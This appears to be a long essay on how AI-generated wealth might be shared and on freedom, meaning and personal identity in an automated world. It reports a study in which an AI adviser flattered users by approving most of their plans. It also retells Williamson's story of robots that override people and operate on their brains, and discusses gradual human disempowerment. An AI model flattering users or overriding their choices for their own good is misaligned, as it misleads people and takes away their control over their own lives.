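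Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", plus another 2% for every 50% the company grows above a baseline. The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), a hostile article, points out that the fund will be worth little if the share price falls, and that the details may change. For every trillion dollars the company is worth, 5% is $50 billion, enough to pay each person on Earth about $6 once. Musk says he intends to give every child in America one share in SpaceX, according to Mint's *Safety net cue*.

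An older proposal would make such promises binding in advance. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives away 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of any above 10%. If world output is $120 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion in profit in a year would owe about $171 billion.

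Companies might sign because such profits are unlikely, so the promise costs them little today. But a company could move its profits to an affiliate that had not signed, or later weaken its commitment. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit a roughly 26% stake.

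Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of computing power, or "universal basic compute", which they could use, sell or give away. If machine intelligence gets as cheap as he expects, a share defined as a fixed number of computing hours would buy less food every year, while a fixed percentage of all computing power would hold its value better. Either way, someone too ill to use their share would have to find a buyer for it.

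The plans differ enormously in size.

| Source of the payment | Who receives it | Yearly amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2021 fund, after ten years | American adults | $13,500 |
| Sanders's fund | All Americans | $1,000 |
| The same dividend, shared worldwide (arithmetic) | Everyone on Earth | $43 |
| Windfall Clause, one company with $2 trillion in profits (arithmetic) | Everyone on Earth | $21 |

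Only the first, $13,500, would come close to replacing a wage, and it is still below the 2025 American poverty guideline of $15,650 for someone living alone. Paying everyone in the United States $1,000 a month without conditions, a form of universal basic income, would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. Sanders's fund would have to be nearly twelve times as large as he estimates to cover that from a 5% dividend.

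Politicians elsewhere are considering similar funds. The British MP Liam Byrne called for one in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister ordered a study of one, but his government has not said who would pay for it or who would qualify, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026). None of these government plans is law.

Public ownership would also change what governments want. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may welcome a government stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. His suspicion is reasonable, because a government that pays its citizens from AI profits would have less to pay them if it slowed the industry down, even for safety.

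### What a cash trial can show

A large American trial tested how people respond to regular payments. It was run because Altman believed AI might make a basic income necessary, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The university also reports that OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois whose household incomes were at most three times the federal poverty level. Of these, 1,000 people chosen at random received $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. Household income averaged about $29,900 beforehand, so the larger payment raised it by 40%.

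The people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower, and their labor market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. For every dollar paid, the household earned about 28 cents less, so it still gained 72 cents. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs or start more businesses. They felt better than the control group in the first year, but not after that. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that 72% of recipients had jobs at the end, against 74% of the control group.

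Opponents of basic income worry that people will stop working, and the trial suggests that some will work a little less. This would hardly matter in an economy where machines could produce just as much without human labor.

The trial is much less informative about other aspects of a world without jobs. All the recipients could look for work, and the payment topped up their income for three years instead of replacing it for life. Working two hours less because you can afford to is very different from being unable to find a job. The program also reached too few people to raise rents or prices, and the recipients did not have to pay for it through taxes. No cash trial of this kind could settle whether people who live on such payments would keep any political power.

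### Which principles support which plan

Rawls's difference principle, which requires inequalities to benefit the worst-off group most, doesn't imply any particular percentage. If companies would invest more under a 30% public stake than under Sanders's 50%, and this would leave the poorest Americans with more over their lives, Rawlsians should prefer 30%. They should also take Albrecht's warning about wages seriously.

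Rawls thought it better to spread the ownership of capital widely than to leave it concentrated and compensate the poor afterwards. Altman's plan fits that preference well because it gives people shares as well as cash. A Rawlsian would welcome the Windfall Clause as a supplement but would not think it enough, since a just society would not let the poorest people's income depend on what companies choose to sign.

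Rawls found basic income harder to accept. He wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs replied in "Why Surfers Should Be Fed" (1991) that good jobs are scarce, so the people who hold them owe something to those who don't. If AI took nearly all the jobs, Rawls's objection would be much weaker, because surfers would have few jobs to refuse.

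Luck egalitarians think people should not be worse off than others through bad luck, but may be worse off through their own choices. On this view, much of the new inequality would be unfair. A worker who had no savings when wages collapsed did not choose to miss the boom, and people do not choose whether their parents are rich. An investor who knowingly gambled on an AI start-up has a better claim to her winnings, at least if others had a real chance to make the same bet. Luck egalitarians would therefore support a large inheritance tax and a grant of capital to every child, and would find Musk's single share far too small. They would also object to paying everyone the same, because a disabled person may need more money to live equally well.

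Luck egalitarians face a problem if people can sell their shares. Trammell and Patel warn that without wages, a family that spent its capital could almost never recover. If an adult gambled everything away, a consistent luck egalitarian might have to leave him in poverty for life, though his children would still have a claim. Sufficientarians would help both him and his children, whatever choices he had made. A fund that keeps the shares and pays people a yearly income suits sufficientarians better than a portfolio people can sell.

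Sufficientarians would also judge Sanders's $1,000 mainly by what else people had. Someone with a decent wage might not need it, but it would be far too little to live on without other income. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally whether some had more. He would not object to trillionaires as such, but he could object if they used their money to leave others without enough.

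Nozick, whose entitlement theory is libertarian, compared taxing earnings to forced labor, so he would reject both Sanders's stock tax and Altman's yearly one. He could accept Musk's gift, Anthropic's pledge and the Windfall Clause because they are voluntary, and he would let a court enforce the clause once a company had signed it. But his theory also requires compensation for past injustice, and many people say AI companies took the material they trained on.

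### Claims of the people behind the training data

Sanders argues that companies built AI from books, art, research and code, often without permission or payment, so society deserves a share (Financial Express, *50% tax on AI companies?*). James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, wants "royalty checks" for all Americans on the same grounds (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*).

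But royalties go to the people who made the work. If the claim rests on authorship, a novelist should get far more than someone who never published anything, so an equal dividend would be wrong. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, over pirated copies. Because the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, the settlement compensated authors for piracy and gave them no share in what the models earn, an arrangement Nozick could accept.

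If the public's claim to AI wealth rests on humanity's shared knowledge, an equal dividend makes sense. But the same argument would apply to drug companies and film studios, which also draw on what earlier generations learned, and few people think the public should own half of each. Defenders can answer that AI differs because it may replace the people it learned from. A translator whose work helped train the system that took her job seems to have a stronger complaint than the general public, and might reasonably ask for more than an equal share.

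The blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the oil industries behind the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska, where the governments owned the oil before anyone drilled for it. Sanders has to show that knowledge belongs to the public in a similar way, although ideas, unlike oil, are not used up and can serve many people at once.

### What builders of AI owe to foreigners

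Sanders wrote that because AI is built on humanity's knowledge, the wealth it creates must benefit humanity, but his fund would pay only Americans, as would OpenAI's proposed fund. Neither would pay the Kenyan workers who labeled disturbing text for OpenAI and took home less than $2 an hour, as *Time* reported in 2023.

Amodei puts income per head at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In his dream scenario, better economic decisions and the spread of new technology each add 10 percentage points to poor countries' annual growth. The table applies his 20% a year for ten years and assumes the rich country grows by 10% a year. In the last row, the poor country also grows by only 10% a year.

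| | Poor country | Rich country | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $2,000 | $75,000 | 37.5 | $73,000 |
| After ten years, at 20% and 10% | $12,400 | $194,500 | 15.7 | $182,100 |
| After ten years, both at 10% | $5,200 | $194,500 | 37.5 | $189,300 |

Amodei's 20% is growth in total output, so if the population grew by 2.5% a year, income per head would reach only about $9,700.

Egalitarians disagree about the second row. The ratio falls by more than half, which helps the poor country when it competes with rich ones for chips or doctors. But the gap in dollars more than doubles. If both growth rates continued, the gap would keep widening for about 34 years, and the poor country would catch up after about 42 years.

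A sufficientarian would mostly welcome this outcome. An income of $12,400 is about $34 a day, while the World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3 a day. An average can hide a lot of poverty, but a country with that income could afford to feed, house and treat everyone. If the rich country had stopped growing instead, the gap would have narrowed to $62,600, but nobody in the poor country would have been better off. Egalitarians have to call this an improvement in at least one respect, while sufficientarians see no improvement at all.

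The sufficientarian view is less attractive once the poor country has enough. The rich country could give away 1% of its income and raise incomes by 16% in a poor country with the same population. A strict sufficientarian would see no duty to do so, but a prioritarian would, because the money does far more good in the poor country.

The last row may be closer to what happens. Poor countries have caught up by bringing modern equipment to workers whose labor they had used badly. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021), argue that this source of growth disappears when machines can operate without workers. Each country's income would then depend on how much capital it had at the start. A country with modest capital can do little alone. In India, Mint calculates, giving 1,000 rupees a month (roughly $11) to adults who earn too little to pay income tax would cost the government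 more than 11 trillion rupees a year.

Philosophers disagree about whether distributive justice crosses borders. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls limited the duty to foreigners to helping poor societies until they could run decent institutions. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that full economic justice applies only among people who live under the same state, because the state imposes its laws on them in their name. Charles Beitz had argued in 1979 that trade and investment tie countries together closely enough for the difference principle to apply worldwide. Luck egalitarians have a simpler reason to agree with Beitz, since nobody chooses where to be born.

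A company or a country that builds AI may owe something to foreigners even if Nagel is right. Foreigners wrote much of the training material. They would also share the risk of superintelligence going wrong, which on Hansson's view gives them a claim to some of the benefits. These arguments don't determine how large the share should be, but they are reasons against a fund that pays only one country's citizens.

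Countries without large AI companies have fewer ways to collect a share. One is to set conditions for foreign investors, as Malaysia does. As part of a $15 billion investment there, Google will spend 600 million ringgit (about 1% of the total) on water supply and train 1,000 people in AI. A government can bargain like this only if companies want to build in its country, and poor countries will no longer be able to attract them with cheap labor when robots can run a factory anywhere.

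## Would people who are provided for by AI still be free?

People who lived on a share of AI's profits might have nothing to offer in return to the government or company that paid them, so even on a high income they could lose all power over it. Malaysia, by contrast, can set conditions for Google because Google wants to build there. People could also leave more and more decisions to machines that choose better than they do, or find that nobody needs anything they can do. These three worries often come up together, but each can arise alone. An heiress with a secure fortune, for example, answers to nobody but may still have no idea how to spend her days.

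### Why a generous provider can still dominate

In January 2026 Amodei suggested that companies might keep paying employees long after their work has lost its economic value. Suppose a woman lives on such a salary. Her boss is kind and has never threatened her. But she has no other income, nobody else would hire her, and she cannot strike because nobody needs her work. Before she criticizes the company in public, she has to think about how its managers might react.

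The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would call her unfree. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) defines freedom as non-domination, or not being subject to another person's will, even if that person is kind. One person dominates another if he can interfere with her choices more or less as he likes, whether or not he ever does. Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, and Pettit adds that no doorkeeper may have the power to shut them. A Roman slave with a kindly master could do as he wished only while the master allowed it, and Pettit thinks the same is true of a worker whose employer can fire her at will.

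People in this position often protect themselves by pleasing the person in charge. IEET's *Freedom* discusses Pettit's example of the wives Mary Wollstonecraft described in the eighteenth century. A wife who charmed her husband into never interfering would still have lived under his power.

Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Great differences in wealth can pass this test, so it allows for AI billionaires, but not ones who could cut off other people's income.

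A government can also be the doorkeeper. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, which left each resident with $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. But in 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the full payment. Pettit accepts that a state needs enough power to protect people from one another, but argues that it must not dominate them itself. Being able to vote out a governor helps prevent that, as long as elections still change what the government does.

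Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, think freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, someone with a reliably generous provider has lost very little freedom. But people's freedom would then depend on how likely governments and companies were to stay generous to people they no longer needed.

### When governments and companies no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that people provided for by AI would still be free. They argue that people influence governments and markets deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also without intending to. A government that depends on people for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably educated, healthy and cooperative. Similarly, companies make what consumers want because consumers have money, which they get mainly by working.

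AI could weaken both kinds of influence. If machines did the work, a government could fund itself by taxing the companies that owned them. If machines also staffed the army and police, there would be no soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but rulers would lose less by ignoring voters. Competition could bring this about without a plot by officials or AI systems. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that insisted on human officials might fall behind its rivals.

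Every plan to share AI wealth through the state has this problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for what people have lost in the market, but it also gains economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people then depend even more on the government continuing to act in their interests.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. A country that lives mostly on income from a resource, which economists call a "rentier state", has little financial reason to educate people it will never need to tax. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil eventually runs out and takes some workers to extract. They are not reassured that people will always want humans to do certain jobs. Parents may prefer human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens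 has little reason to pay for schools.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair criticism of any timetable, and people would keep considerable leverage if AI stalled while it still needed human help. But a temporary interruption would only postpone the problem unless people used the time to strengthen their institutions.

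### Oil states as evidence

Countries with similar resource wealth have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. An AI-run police force could remove that threat.

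Studies of many countries have also produced conflicting results on whether oil wealth harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) reanalyzed the data and found that oil hindered democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began collecting most of the profits. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

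Norway is the usual example of success. It was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, so the government still needs people to work and pay taxes, and every oil state so far has relied on human labor.

The link between work and power is also weaker than the theory suggests, because being needed gives people power only if they can withhold their work. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and have few rights there. Slaveholders in the American South depended on the labor of people who had no rights.

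People who don't work can still have political power. The political scientist Andrea Campbell (2003) found that Social Security helped make older Americans unusually active in politics, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. But pensioners also have workers on their side, because they have working children and younger voters expect to need a pension themselves. If everyone were a pensioner, there would be no workers to take their side.

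The evidence supports a weaker claim than Drago and Laine's. A government that doesn't need its people may neglect them, but strong democratic institutions make this less likely, at least if they exist before the government stops needing its people.

### Keeping power without work

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much influence people still have over the economy and the law, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop people from losing influence altogether. Drago and Laine want stronger democratic institutions and an economy that keeps people at its center. Such an economy becomes harder to achieve as AI gets better at everything people do.

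AI might also help citizens resist. In 2024 Amodei imagined everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped overthrow the Serbian ruler Slobodan Milošević, and hoped dictators would be unable to block it. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. But if a company could alter or switch off these delegates, it would have power over the people who relied on them, so people would be safer if they owned and ran their own.

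The same reasoning applies to income. A constitutional right to a payment protects people better than a yearly budget decision, and shares they own outright protect them better still, as long as the courts enforce property rights. Several independent sources of income would also protect them better than one, because no single official could stop them all.

### Advice that is usually right

A woman with a secure income and a responsive government could still let an AI make her decisions for her. Suppose an assistant has tracked her health, spending and friendships for twenty years and can predict better than she can which job, diet and husband would suit her. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good, so nobody is treating her paternalistically if she asks for the assistant's advice and can ignore it. But it would be paternalistic for her insurer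 to make the assistant block her late-night wine orders, even if this helped her sleep.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force an adult to do something. One of his arguments was that people usually know their own feelings and circumstances best. That argument fails if an AI assistant knows better. Another was that people develop judgment by making choices: "The mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used." Mill conceded that others might safely guide a person who never used his own judgment along a good path, but asked what that person would then be worth as a human being. This second argument gets stronger as the assistant's advice improves, because people have less reason to think for themselves.

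Nudges fall between advice and force. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein (2008) used the term for ways of presenting options that steer people without forbidding anything or changing economic incentives much. The standard example is enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. Sunstein argued in 2024 that AI "choice engines" could improve on ordinary nudges by fitting them to each person, though he warned that companies could use the engines to exploit people.

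So far most nudges have been weak. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) examined 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people, and found that the average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points. An AI assistant that knew each user well might change behavior much more. Its steering could also be harder to notice, because if each user saw something different, there would be no standard version to compare it with.

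### What AI advice does to decisions

People already ask chatbots to settle personal questions. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, distinguish between asking a model what to do and asking it for help in deciding, such as by laying out the options. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, requests for the model's own judgment became more common between 2023 and 2026. The researchers also analyzed 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories. These people tended to underestimate how often they relied on the model's judgment, and often disliked what they learned. It is hard to say they freely chose a habit they hadn't noticed. But the group was small, and the study didn't measure whether the habit weakened their judgment.

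In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice changes a decision about real money. Each participant said how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided without advice. The final sample, including the human advisers, was 572 people. Participants rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. But the average amounts they chose to give did not differ statistically significantly, at £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

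The result is less reassuring than it looks, because talking to the AI could have lowered the average gift by as much as £10 or raised it by as much as £1, compared with no advice (own calculation from the reported test). The AI also adapted to its users. When researchers put the choice directly to the model, it chose to give everything away all 20 times, but when it named an amount in conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It approved of the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, so an adviser like this is more likely to flatter people than to control them.

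Some evidence suggests that people follow AI advice about their own lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to the study's title, the advice did not improve their well-being. But in another experiment that *Tailored to you* cites, few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

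Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor way to measure its influence on them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews evidence that people can come to rely on an AI more without trusting it more. In the donation experiment, people trusted the AI more but donated about the same amount.

### What AI help does to skills

The evidence on skills is more worrying. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) let Turkish high-school students practice mathematics with GPT-4. These students did 48% better in practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam when no one had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

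Experts may lose skills as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The study was not a randomized trial, so something else may have caused the drop.

None of these studies tested whether people become worse at running their own lives. Losing a skill such as arithmetic may not matter much if a machine is always available to do it, but people need judgment to decide whether the machine's advice fits their values and when to stop listening to it.

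Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about an extreme form of guidance. Robots arrive with orders "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over all work and forbid anything dangerous. When people are unhappy about this, the robots operate on their brains to make them content. The hero, Underhill, insists that he is happy so they won't operate on him, and then sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

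The people in the story are safe, and many of them are cheerful. If only happiness mattered, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with their lives. Pettit can explain it with Berlin's argument that a prisoner doesn't become free by learning to like prison. Mill would object even without the surgery, because Underhill makes no choices of his own. Limiting the robots to giving advice would solve most of these problems, but Underhill might still have nothing to do.

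### Would people choose a pleasant life without effort?

In the best-known thought experiment on this question, Nozick imagined in 1974 a machine that would give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in touch with reality.

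Experiments suggest that people refuse the experience machine partly because they prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Just under half chose to stay when he told them nothing about their real life, compared with 87% when he said they were really prisoners and half when he said they were really rich artists in Monaco. Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of his students rejected the machine for themselves, but only 45% rejected it for a stranger who had already spent half his life in one.

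These results weaken Nozick's argument but don't refute it. If people cared only about pleasant experiences, hardly anyone would want to leave a machine that provided them, yet about half of De Brigard's students wanted to. Both studies asked students about an imaginary case, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

Unlike a man in Nozick's machine, a man who didn't have to work because AI provided for him could have real friends, climb real mountains and know the truth about his situation. He would lose only part of what Nozick described, the sense that what he does makes a difference.

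The Irish philosopher John Danaher accepts much of that loss in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end. He worries more that machines will also take over science, charity and politics, so that nothing good happens because of human effort. His preferred answer is a life of games, in a broad sense that includes sports, crafts and virtual worlds. He relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A chess player could reach checkmate faster by moving the pieces however she liked, but then she wouldn't be playing chess. Playing within the rules takes real skill, even if nobody else needs it. A critic can reply that games are satisfying partly because they are a break from more important things.

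In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom extends the problem beyond jobs. People without jobs might still exercise, shop, study and raise children. But a pill could replace exercise, a machine could choose better clothes, and a robot might be a better parent. He calls this deep redundancy, where effort has lost its practical point even in private life. He thinks much would remain, including pleasure, beauty and activities that people do for their own sake. Some purposes would also be hard to hand over to a machine, such as attending a sister's wedding because she wants her brother there.

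Amodei gives a similar but shorter reply, pointing out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys cycling up mountains even though someone else is faster, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. He finds the economic problem harder than the problem of meaning.

The point about being the best is convincing, but AI may still compete with human relationships. People value friends partly because they need them, and a machine might be more patient, more available and more amusing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks, and the flattering AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. The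 study was short, but it suggests that companies would have to design AI differently if relationships are to replace work. In *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, Collier calls Amodei's view an emerging consensus and is skeptical of it.

### People who already live without work

Unemployment usually makes people unhappy, and lost income explains only part of it. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only factory had closed. People had far more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before. They were also very poor, so their experience is a bad guide to life in a world of abundance.

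In a more recent experiment, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) offered some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and gave others the same amount of money without work. The paid work improved mental well-being considerably, while the money alone did very little. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. But refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill their days, so the study is better evidence that idleness is harmful than that having a job is valuable.

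Social expectations probably explain some of the misery of unemployment. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although they had no job before or after. Once they retired, they were no longer failing to do what others expected of them. If nobody had a job, the shame of not working might disappear, which supports Amodei's view that people need to separate their self-worth from their economic value.

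Other retirees mostly cope well. Using German data, Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein (2012) found that people who retired by choice were about as satisfied with life as before, while those who had to retire became less satisfied. That is a warning for a society in which everyone has to stop working at once.

Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later. Unearned money evidently didn't make their lives worse. But most winners keep working and cut back only a little, so their experience shows only what happens when people become rich in a society that still has jobs for them.

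Retirees and lottery winners grew up expecting to work, and many have careers to look back on. A child born after the last job disappeared would have to find out what she was good at even though no one needed her skills.

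## Would someone who merged with a machine be the same person?

Some technologists think people could stay useful and keep some say over the future by merging with the machines that outperform them. Merging would help these people only if they survived it, and philosophers disagree about when they would.

### The argument for merging

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman calls a merge between people and AI "probably our best-case scenario". He assumes that superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first. He argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people should try to be on the same team as the AI. Otherwise, he expects humanity to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

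Musk made a similar argument when he presented Neuralink's plans in 2019. He said even a friendly AI would leave people behind, but a fast enough brain-computer interface would let them keep up. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of people's thinking to grow until it far outweighs the biological part. He sees this as continuing what people have always done with tools.

In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. A critic's article in The Nation (2026) contrasts this with his older essay. But the two statements are compatible, since someone who merged with an AI might well call it an augmentation.

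"Merging" can mean at least three things. With a brain-computer interface, a living brain still does the thinking. Gradual replacement swaps parts of the brain for artificial ones until little or nothing biological remains. Mind uploading does without the brain altogether. Altman uses the word even more loosely, and thinks the merge began when people started taking direction from their phones.

Interfaces are the only form of merging that exists today, and they may not be enough for people to keep up with AI. "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2024), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but think and act at only about ten bits a second, whether they are typing or playing Tetris. It concludes that a faster connection would help little, because the brain itself is slow. If this is right, people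 who wanted to keep up with superintelligence would have to rebuild or abandon their brains, the changes that raise the greatest doubts about survival.

Even then, any human part might slow the combination down. Teams of a person and a computer used to beat computers playing alone at chess, but chess programs have become so strong that a human partner now adds almost nothing.

### One woman, four procedures

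Suppose a 60-year-old woman called Nora is considering four procedures.

- **Memory implant.** A chip lets her remember every name, face and page she comes across. The rest of her brain stays as it is.
- **Neuron-by-neuron replacement.** Over 100 months, tiny robots replace each of her neurons with a device that does exactly what the neuron did.
- **Destructive scan.** A machine freezes her brain, slices it and scans the slices. A computer then runs an exact emulation.
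- **Harmless scan.** A scanner copies her brain while she sleeps. One Nora wakes up in the clinic and another wakes up in the computer, and each is sure that she is the real one.

Assume for now that every artificial version is conscious and behaves exactly as Nora would.

Animalists think a person is a human organism. The philosopher Eric Olson argued in *The Human Animal* (1997) that someone like Nora exists as long as her body is alive, even if she falls into a permanent coma. On this view, an implant threatens her existence no more than an artificial hip would. A computer is not an organism, so no mind running on one could be Nora, even if it remembered her childhood perfectly. Replacing her neurons one by one is harder to judge. She could survive losing the parts of her brain that think, but she would probably die when devices replaced her brainstem, which keeps her heart and lungs working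 and which Olson considers essential to an animal's life.

According to psychological theories, which go back to John Locke, a person's survival depends on a chain of memories, intentions and character traits. All four procedures preserve this chain. Nora survives the destructive scan if any reliable cause can continue the chain, but not if it needs its normal cause, a living brain.

The harmless scan is harder for these theories to handle. The two Noras can't both be identical to the woman who fell asleep, because they would then be identical to each other, and there are two of them. Some theorists therefore add that the chain must not branch. But this has the strange result that a woman could cease to exist because of a brain scan that left her body unharmed.

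Nozick proposed a way around this in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his closest-continuer theory, a later person is Nora if that person continues her closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. The woman in the clinic is therefore Nora after the harmless scan, because she is the closest continuer. If the scan is destructive, the emulation may be Nora. The drawback is that Nora's survival depends on events in another room. If a technician forgot to destroy the brain, the emulation would be somebody else, even though the emulation itself would be no different.

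Other philosophers, including Richard Swinburne, who believes in souls, think identity is a further fact that no amount of information about bodies and memories can settle. On their view, at most one of the two claimants is Nora, and there is a truth about which one, but no test could reveal it.

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity rather than identity. Nora can be connected and continuous in this way with two later people at once. On this view, she should regard the destructive scan as about as good as ordinary survival. Once she knew what would happen to her brain and memories, she would learn nothing more by asking whether the emulation was "really" her.

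| | Memory implant | Neuron-by-neuron replacement | Destructive scan | Harmless scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism | She survives | She probably dies when the brainstem goes | She dies | She is the woman in the clinic |
| Psychological continuity | She survives | She survives | She survives if any reliable cause will do | Neither claimant, if the chain must not branch |
| Closest continuer | She survives | She survives if the result is close enough | She survives if the emulation is close enough | She is the woman in the clinic |
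| Soul or further fact | She presumably survives | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | At most one claimant, and nobody can tell which |
| Parfit | She keeps what matters | She keeps what matters | She keeps what matters | Both claimants have what matters |

The theories agree that someone who gets the implant would still be the same person, so the interfaces that Musk and Altman are funding raise little doubt on this point. But the theories disagree about nearly all the changes that would let people keep up with a superintelligence.

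### Two arguments that cannot both be right

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives one argument that uploading kills people and another that it doesn't.

The pessimistic argument starts from the harmless scan. The woman in the clinic keeps Nora's house, friends and savings, presumably because she is Nora and the copy isn't. If the copy isn't Nora while her brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn the copy into her, so on this argument the destructive scan kills her.

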